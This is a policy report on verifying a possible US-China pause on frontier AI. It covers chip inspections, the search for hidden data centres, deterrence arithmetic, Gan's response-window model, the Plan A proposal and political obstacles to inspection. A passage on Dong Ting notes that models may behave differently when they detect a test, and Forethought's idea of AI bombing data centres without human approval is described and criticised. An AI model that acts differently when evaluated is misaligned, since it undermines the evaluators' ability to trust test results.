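The layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, and they can also expose attempts to get around the technical ones. The papers on OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini name 85, 222 and 712 core contributors respectively, any of whom might report a violation. To protect those who do, Baker and colleagues suggest that the host regularly send many employees to a building guarded by the inspectors, so that it can't easily tell who talked. A government could still pick a small, very loyal team, and no one knows how often that would succeed.

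Baker and colleagues do not estimate how many years the technical layers would take. They say only that a cheat could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024, are somewhat more specific:

- Inspectors could count chips and install cameras at once, given access to the buildings.
- Engineers could probably design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. It would compare a chip's memory with the work that the host had declared.
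- With a few years of work, developers could probably train AI systems of the kind that existed in 2024 to refuse to help break an agreement. More capable systems might be much harder to train in this way.
- Most of the other methods need years of research before anyone could use them.

The two-year estimate is for development work, so the two years begin only once that work is funded. Baker and colleagues list grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on such add-on devices, and another $2–10 million expected from a 2025 announcement that also covered other hardware. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of the chips.

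Prototypes are at an early stage too. When Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026, they had tested their gateway only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built full-speed devices with some of the same functions. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so cost is a weak reason not to build one.

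*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using chip export controls to test inspection methods that a later AI agreement could adopt. Under these controls, the seller's government has to find out whether restricted chips are still where the buyer said they would be. It could ask for video of the data centre, or have an auditor direct a live walk through the building by video link. The paper rates both methods as relatively established. A newer idea is to ask the buyer at short notice to send back certain chips, which it could not do if it had secretly passed them on. These checks would work less well between governments. A buyer who refuses them can lose access to future chips, but that threat is weaker against a state that makes its own.

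Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology. If a host let inspectors live at its data centres and watch every rack, the inspectors would need fewer sophisticated devices. The tools needed therefore depend partly on how much access the two governments would tolerate.

### Can anyone find chips that a state has not declared?

A state with secret data centres could evade an agreement even if inspections of its declared ones were perfect. Baker and colleagues note that a state that cheats will normally choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting cheating at a declared facility but only a 30% chance of finding a secret one, their overall chance of catching a cheat would be about 30%.

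Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three problems. Inspectors must prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight earlier proposals and found that these focus more on the monitored chips than on the other two problems.

Public information gives some idea of how hard the search would be. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it has located data centres that house 15% of them, or about 3 million. It used building permits, company documents and satellite pictures and looked only for large sites, so a government could find considerably more. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building, and attributes another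 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder and that roughly a million chips would remain unexplained. Most of these probably belong to small firms that nobody has asked about their chips. But a million chips, if each were as powerful as an H100, could fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and there are many more small sites to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

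The 10-megawatt figure is rough because it comes from a single test of a program that classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do much better, since they have sharper images and can combine them with intercepted messages and informants' reports. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

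The stricter the limit on computation, the more it matters that satellites can miss small sites. At the rate used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s, just too small for satellites to find, would reach the strictest proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. It would need a month for 10²⁵ and eight years for the loosest limit, 10²⁷. The draft agreement that Scher co-wrote sets the strictest limit and would place clusters as small as 16 H100s under monitoring. Satellites can reliably see only sites more than 600 times that size, so such an agreement would have to rely mainly on chip records, informants and the host's own declarations.

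Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as algorithms improve and an agreement has to lower its limit, the search for hidden sites would fail before the other parts of the system. Inspectors at a declared facility check each chip, and monitors at a factory record each chip, so their methods work much the same whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 1,000, although a lower limit raises the costs. A search from outside depends on the size of the building, its power use and the number of people who know about it, all of which shrink with the number of chips.

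The argument is convincing about which part is weakest, but less convincing about how strong the others are. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem of monitored chips solvable largely because inspectors could, in the worst case, cut power to the whole site. That would stop a violation, but it would also stop everything else the data centre does, and the host state would have to give foreign inspectors access to the power switch. They also don't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other's officials were enforcing the rules.

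If monitors could track every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of the agreement. After that, a state could not add to its secret stock, and the chips in it would gradually wear out. Until they did, however, better algorithms would let the state do more with each chip.

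## How soon must a breach be found for an agreement to hold?

No inspection system could guarantee finding every hidden chip. American arms controllers faced the same problem with missiles, so they settled for a standard short of perfect detection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it is confident that it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Under this standard, some cheating may go unnoticed if it is too small or too slow to matter.

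The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, breaks the standard into three questions. Can a state detect cheating better than its rival can hide it? Does the treaty meet the state's needs, given the rival's record and the harm a violation would do? Can the state reverse that harm in time? Under the second question, the same inspections could be good enough for one rival but not for another.

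People can still argue about which violations are significant. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. Someone who dislikes a treaty can always ask for more certain verification.

For AI, the time available to find a breach depends heavily on how much computing it takes to do something dangerous. For the hidden site of 10,000 chips considered earlier, it would range from three days under the strictest proposed limit to eight years under the loosest.

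### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It decides how often to inspect based on how quickly it aims to notice that material is missing.

| Type of material | Example | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Usable in a bomb without further enrichment, not yet in a reactor | Separated plutonium | One month |
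| The same, but inside used reactor fuel | Plutonium in spent fuel | Three months |
| Needs further processing to become bomb material | Low-enriched uranium | One year |

The deadline for finding a breach should roughly match the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into parts for a bomb, according to IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The guidance assumes that the country has already built the secret facilities, tested the process and assembled the rest of the bomb. The agency can accept longer deadlines in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

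AI inspectors could likewise assume that a cheating state already had the code, data and staff, and estimate how long its hidden chips would need to produce a dangerous model. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, that time would shrink, whereas the time it takes to turn plutonium into bomb parts changes little from year to year. Yearly inspections that were frequent enough at the start of an AI agreement might be too rare by the third year.

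### What happens after detection?

Finding a breach in time is useful only if somebody then acts on it. Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, asked "after detection—what?" in a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for RAND, that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating.

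Whether a state gains by cheating depends on both the chance of detection and the consequences. Let *B* be what it gains if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and let *L* be what it loses if the other side finds out in time and responds, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. This is negative when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*), which makes cheating unattractive.

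If *B* is 4, the chance of detection must exceed 80% when the loss *L* is 1, 50% when *L* is 4, and 20% when *L* is 16. A state can therefore make up for mediocre inspections with a severe response.

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. A restorative response puts both sides where they would have been without the agreement. Iklé thought this would deter little, because a cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, *L* is then zero and only certain detection is enough. A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off than before, for example by starting a military build-up that the cheat cannot match. The injured state has to pay for that build-up and accept a more dangerous rivalry, and the cheat has to believe that the injured state will do so.

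Doubt that the other government will respond to a breach weakens deterrence as much as doubt that inspectors will find it. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a breach, but the cheating state expects only a 50% chance that the other government will act on the finding. The chance that the breach is both found and acted on is then 45%, which would not be enough to deter the cheating state even if *B* and *L* were equal.

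### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal called Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal between the United States and China. In the plan's scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

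Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped to write the plan, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a state secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

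If that is right, hidden chips would not threaten a five-year pause. But it is the planners' own estimate, and it doesn't cover a state that secretly uses its declared chips to break the pause. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the November 2026 paper whose payoffs appeared earlier, partly tests plans like this one.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up methods that spread from the leader. At first, the leader's methods account for about 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so the figure is an assumption rather than a finding.

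Now suppose both countries stop improving their best models but keep building data centres during a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts to cheat in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as at the beginning. It can catch up in 5.74 months, even though its best declared model is as far behind as before.

The response window is the time a state has to act after its rival begins to cheat and before the cheating becomes decisive. Gan treats the cheating as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, an assumption this report questioned earlier. On that assumption, the leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example the leader can restart immediately, so its window is the full catch-up time.

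With the payoffs given earlier, a state that cheats successfully gets 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it would get from a mutual pause, a gain of 0.7. If the other side finds out in time and restarts, both race and get 1.0 each, so the cheater ends up 1.5 worse off than under the pause. By the formula above, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, for the agreement to hold.

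That percentage stays the same throughout the pause, but inspectors have less and less time to achieve it. They therefore need more monitoring, which both countries have to pay for. Neither will pay more than 1.5, because it gains only that much from a pause compared with a race.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
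|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

When the follower's catch-up time is 6.89 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs exactly 1.5, and the pause is worth no more than a race. Catch-up time falls to this length, which Gan calls the critical window, after 18.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

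The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Verified safety research on both sides | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
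| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | It never starts |

Verified safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and will pay more to prevent it. When monitoring costs half as much, the model stops at month 31.8 because the pause is due to end after 36 months anyway, and a follower that started to cheat any later would not catch up before the leader restarted.

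The last row shows that a pause is harder to arrange between near equals. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in only 4.4 months at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in this case.

### How far do the dates apply to a real agreement?

These dates come from a single-author working paper and depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, so the decimal places reflect only the exactness of the arithmetic. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter cheating, but in its glossary it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

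The model also includes the resources that countries spend on monitoring but not the risk that inspections will reveal their secrets to a rival. If that risk had the same effect as a higher price, it would not have to be very large to matter. In Gan's example, raising the price of monitoring by about three-quarters stops the agreement from starting.

A government might also want protection in case deterrence fails. With a 32% chance of timely detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. That risk is hard to accept if a successful breakout would be a catastrophe for the other side, even if the attempt would be irrational. To reduce it to 10% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring. Each would lose 5.2 from that much monitoring, far more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing.

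Compute would grow much more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's example, so the window would shrink more slowly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites the plan's own figures for compute growth from 2034 to 2040, which work out at one doubling every one to three years, compared with every six months in Gan's example. But China would also nearly catch up with the United States in compute, and companies would have to publish their algorithms. The two countries would then be close to the near-equal case, in which Gan's agreement is hardest to sustain.

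Forethought, a research organisation, worries that the window for finding a breach could shrink to days during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster with little human help. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make one about five times as fast. Under Plan A, total compute would grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and again by 2040. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

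A breach on that timescale would be over before a monthly inspection. The estimate extrapolates a rough rule across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, so the exact numbers are very uncertain. But Gan's model also implies that the more compute accumulates during a pause, the less time there is to respond to a breach.

Forethought therefore leans towards stopping the growth of compute and letting software advance slowly. In Gan's model, the response window would then stop shrinking. But better software can leak to secret projects much more easily than chips can, and the search for hidden chips would become more urgent.

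### Which responses would a cheat believe?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, lists possible responses to a violation that run from doing nothing, through diplomatic pressure and sanctions, to military action. A paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, calls the response probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. For a breach of an AI pause, the main options would look roughly like this:

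| Response | What the cheat would lose | Why it might not expect the response |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | Reputation | The evidence may be secret, and attention fades |
| Sanctions or a ban on chip sales | Money and future compute | They hurt the other side too, and work slowly |
| Restarting the paused programme | Its head start, and the benefits of the pause | The other side may fear a race more than falling behind |
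| A larger military or AI build-up | Its position in the long run | It is expensive and makes the rivalry more dangerous |
| Disabling or destroying data centres | Most of its compute | It may retaliate in the same way |

Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious cheats than on adventurous ones. He also thought that an injured government would often not want to spoil its other plans with the cheat. Roberts is a little more hopeful, and reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, though North Korea still went on to build nuclear weapons.

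Sanctions and accusations are probably too slow for an AI breach. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, and took almost four years to open a formal investigation into China's Phase One purchases. In Gan's example, even a two-month delay between finding a breach and restarting would shorten the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

Disputes over the evidence would add to the delay. Iklé wanted proof that the public would accept as "authoritative and impartial". By 2001, according to Roberts, many American allies no longer trusted Washington's evidence, partly because of its unproven claim that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Allies also found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish anyone. Gan's model has no such disputes because every finding in it is assumed to be true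 and public.

Plan A relies on a much faster and harsher response. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would then fall back on chips they had kept in reserve, and China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having about a tenth as much. The deal would also require China to destroy American chip factories and robots and risk losing its own, which by then could make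 up most of its economy.

Fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence, but in Plan A it would discourage the injured side from enforcing the deal. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat easier to believe, but it would leave no human to catch a false alarm and would contradict the understanding on military AI that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

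A threat to restart the paused programme is more believable because a government can carry it out at home and usually wants to. Restarting is restorative in Iklé's sense, but it can still hurt a cheating state that preferred the pause to a race. Restoration leaves the cheat "even", in Iklé's term, only if it did not value the agreement.

However, the threat works only if the injured country would rather race than wait. In Gan's main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join a race that would probably kill everyone, and the follower would know it. A government that agreed to pause because it feared a race would therefore struggle to convince anyone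 that it would start one. In this scenario, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

Where the threat is believable, a government can strengthen it by keeping its engineers and chips ready to restart training at once. But inspectors from the other side would see this readiness and have to work out whether the government was preparing to answer a breach or to commit one.

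## Would Washington and Beijing accept inspection?

All the inspection schemes described so far require governments to open their data centres to a rival, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to do so. Mistrust is an obvious reason, but a state that mistrusts its rival should also want to inspect it more. It is less clear why a state that means to keep its word would refuse to admit inspectors.

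### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see how to attack. Such agreements would otherwise benefit both sides, since two rivals that both limited their weapons could save money and keep the same balance of power. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they are rare, because each state could let the other inspect anywhere.

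Inspections face a transparency-security trade-off. They must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but little enough that the inspecting state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, for instance by attacking.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a state will comply only if the chance of detecting a breach is at least 50%, and that keeping the agreement is worth 4 to the inspecting state.

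| Type of inspection | Chance of detecting a breach | What the inspecting state could gain by exploiting what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 1 |
| Visits to declared sites | 60% | 3 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 6 |

Only visits to declared sites can support an agreement, because satellites miss too much and unlimited visits reveal too much. If the declared sites also held other military secrets, visits to them might reveal too much as well. No type of inspection would then work, even if both states sincerely wanted the agreement.

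Iraq shows what can happen when the trade-off is severe. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government that closed a data centre to inspectors might likewise be innocent of the breach they suspected.

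A state can also fear inspection because it would reveal weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can object that inspectors will spy. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence. They overruled it and accepted inspections under the INF Treaty. The perceived danger of inspection therefore depends partly on who in the government assesses it.

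### Is AI too widely used to inspect?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. It compares 24 military technologies on two features. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

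| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". In the late 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Washington replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

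Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and armed forces and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that governments agree on rules for behaviour instead, because others can see its effects, though only after the harm has occurred.

This pessimism fits a ban on military AI better than a cap on compute. Inspectors enforcing a ban would have to tell military programs from similar civilian ones, whereas a cap on all large training runs would only require them to measure each run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles so that nobody had to distinguish military ones. That would have been easier to check but very expensive for the civilian economy. A cap on training runs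 would be much milder, though it would still restrict commercial models. It would also leave the second problem unsolved, since the same data centres would still hold many other secrets.

### What could inspectors learn in a data centre?

Data centres contain trade secrets, such as the code and methods a company uses to train its models. Some may do work for intelligence agencies, and even the timing of that work could be useful to a rival. A model's weights are probably the most valuable secret, because a thief who copied them could use the model straight away.

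Fear of losing trade secrets makes inspection harder but has not always prevented it. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving them less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe argue that West Germany could accept inspections because its nuclear plants revealed little about its other military capabilities. Inspectors at a large data centre might learn much more about a country's military.

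Even a count of chips could be sensitive. A complete Chinese list would show Washington how far behind China was and might reveal chips that had reached China despite American export controls. The United States could then use the list to close the smuggling routes. China might therefore want to hide some chips even if it intended to obey a limit on how it used them. To get a complete list, Washington might have to promise not to use it to enforce export controls, and China would be unable to check that promise.

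### Can privacy-preserving checks solve the problem?

The technical answer is to give inspectors proof without revealing secrets. Under the methods described earlier, they would leave a data centre with hashes and pass-or-fail results instead of code or weights. The INF Treaty is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the United States found a way to identify banned missiles at a Soviet factory without seeing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit this and other limits on inspections with making the treaty acceptable.

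Hashes can protect the computers' contents, but inspectors would still learn where the buildings are, how many chips they hold and how much power they use. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. A neutral organisation could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state had complied, but each government would worry that the other had recruited some of the staff, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

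Intelligence agencies would probably demand that their own data centres be exempt. The nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An exemption could be harmless if the exempt sites had very few chips, but the earlier example showed that even a fairly small site, with 10,000 chips, could break some of the proposed limits within about a month. The agreement would therefore have to cap the number of exempt chips, and inspectors could not check that cap in the usual way.

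### What does China object to?

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the AI dialogue. The best guides to what China might say about inspection are therefore its scholars and its complaints about American policy.

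Dong Ting, who works at the same centre, supports verification. Dong argued in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026) that governments should develop ways of checking AI while they still distrust each other, as the Cold War rivals did with weapons, rather than try to build trust before they cooperate. Dong wants outside parties to run tests that others can repeat, and systems to keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

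Dong objects to who designs the tests. American institutions write most of the standards for judging American models, and Dong says that terms such as "responsible scaling" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Dong's main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company first released only to selected institutions. Dong thinks the selection depended more on political alliances than on safety records.

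The charge of favouritism is only partly convincing. As of September, the American restrictions on releasing new models did not apply to Chinese models that anyone can download, according to the Center for American Progress. In October, however, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry objected strongly, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). But Dong's worry about standards doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If one country writes the tests, it can decide what counts as a breach, so China has good reason to insist on helping to write them.

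Dong also acknowledges that the two governments would still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data should come from, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Dong therefore wants checks to be continuous and jointly designed. But Dong writes as an academic, and it is unclear whether the Chinese government would let foreigners carry out such checks in its data centres.

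### Chip controls as an obstacle

Beijing's most persistent complaint is about American controls on chip exports. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States left these controls out of its September proposal. Earlier that month, Xiao had advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

The US Commerce Department issued new chip export restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence to receive advanced American chips, because Washington sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Overseas data centres that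 serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips economic coercion. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, suggested that the dispute might affect the AI dialogue.

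The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, according to an American press release that Global Times cites. Global Times also cites a Politico report that Bessent, who speaks for the United States in the AI talks, had pushed the rule through. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the United States is mainly trying to keep China behind, even as it asks to discuss shared dangers. They might then expect inspectors to serve the same purpose.

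The controls have not ended the talks, since the leaders met as planned. They could help an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections. But this offer may be losing its value, because China would give up less to get American chips if it relied on them less. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Bessent said three days later that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, although he thought the industry was probably many years behind.

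### What does the United States object to?

Many American critics expect China to cheat. The R Street Institute opposes an AI treaty for this reason. Even the Center for American Progress, which supports the talks, points to China's long record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property. White House officials have accused Chinese companies of improperly using the outputs of American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation.

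These suspicions are a reason to reject unchecked promises and to want inspections instead. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) raises a problem that inspections can't solve. It argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The record is more mixed. The United States left the INF Treaty, though only five years after accusing Russia of a breach, and it said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood.

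Another objection is that any limit would waste the American lead. Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. If he is right, a limit could harm the United States even if inspectors proved that China was obeying it. Better verification wouldn't resolve this objection, because it depends on how much the lead protects the country and how dangerous it would be to keep racing.

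Trump has made a similar argument. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The "joint guardrails" he announced in November may mean he has changed his mind, but they could be much weaker than a limit on development.

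The United States would also have to accept inspectors at home, which it has been reluctant to do before. In the early 1980s it proposed letting missile inspectors go anywhere at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Washington would probably react the same way if Chinese inspectors asked to see every large American data centre.

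Even a government that wanted inspections might not want to ask first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* explains that supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow worry that seeming too eager could lead the other side to demand concessions in unrelated disputes. If Washington asked for inspections of AI, Beijing could demand looser limits on chip exports in return.

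### Who would run the inspections?

If both leaders did agree to inspections, they would need officials who understood the technology and had the power to open doors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has an agency with both. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". These are some of its examples:

| Organisation | Strength | Weakness |
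|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The most experience in the US government of testing frontier models | Cannot block a release, and companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US Office of the National Cyber Director | Helped draft the June 2026 order on frontier AI | Focuses on defending computer networks |
| US National Security Agency | Technical skill and political weight | An intelligence agency, so an awkward partner for early talks |
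| US Treasury | Leads the talks and has the president's backing | Small staff and little history in AI |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Approves generative AI services | No specialised body for frontier risks |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Represents China in AI talks | Cannot direct the agencies that manage AI |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Connects leading safety researchers and institutes | A network that does not test models itself |

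CAISI also shows how politics can weaken a technical agency. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its model evaluations.

The gap would matter even more for inspections than for talks. China's Foreign Ministry could sign an agreement, but it could not order the armed forces or the industry ministry to let anyone into a data centre. CAISI has no power to make an American company admit Chinese inspectors, although it could supply skilled inspectors of its own. Each government would first have to give some organisation the power to order access.

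Asia Society also blames the gap for the end of the 2024 Geneva dialogue. It says the dialogue ended after the change of American president because generalist diplomats and White House officials had run it. That may have made the dialogue easier to drop, but Washington's loss of interest is a simpler explanation. Asia Society considers mistrust and competition the more fundamental problems.

In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can sometimes make arms control agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. A new government might therefore accept inspections that its predecessor refused, though it might lack the agencies to carry them out.

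### Who is asking for verification?

Much of the pressure for verification comes from the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. According to the Center for American Progress, the letter did not specify a way to do this. Anthropic then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

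Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators be placed inside AI companies, followed by coordination across the industry and then between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

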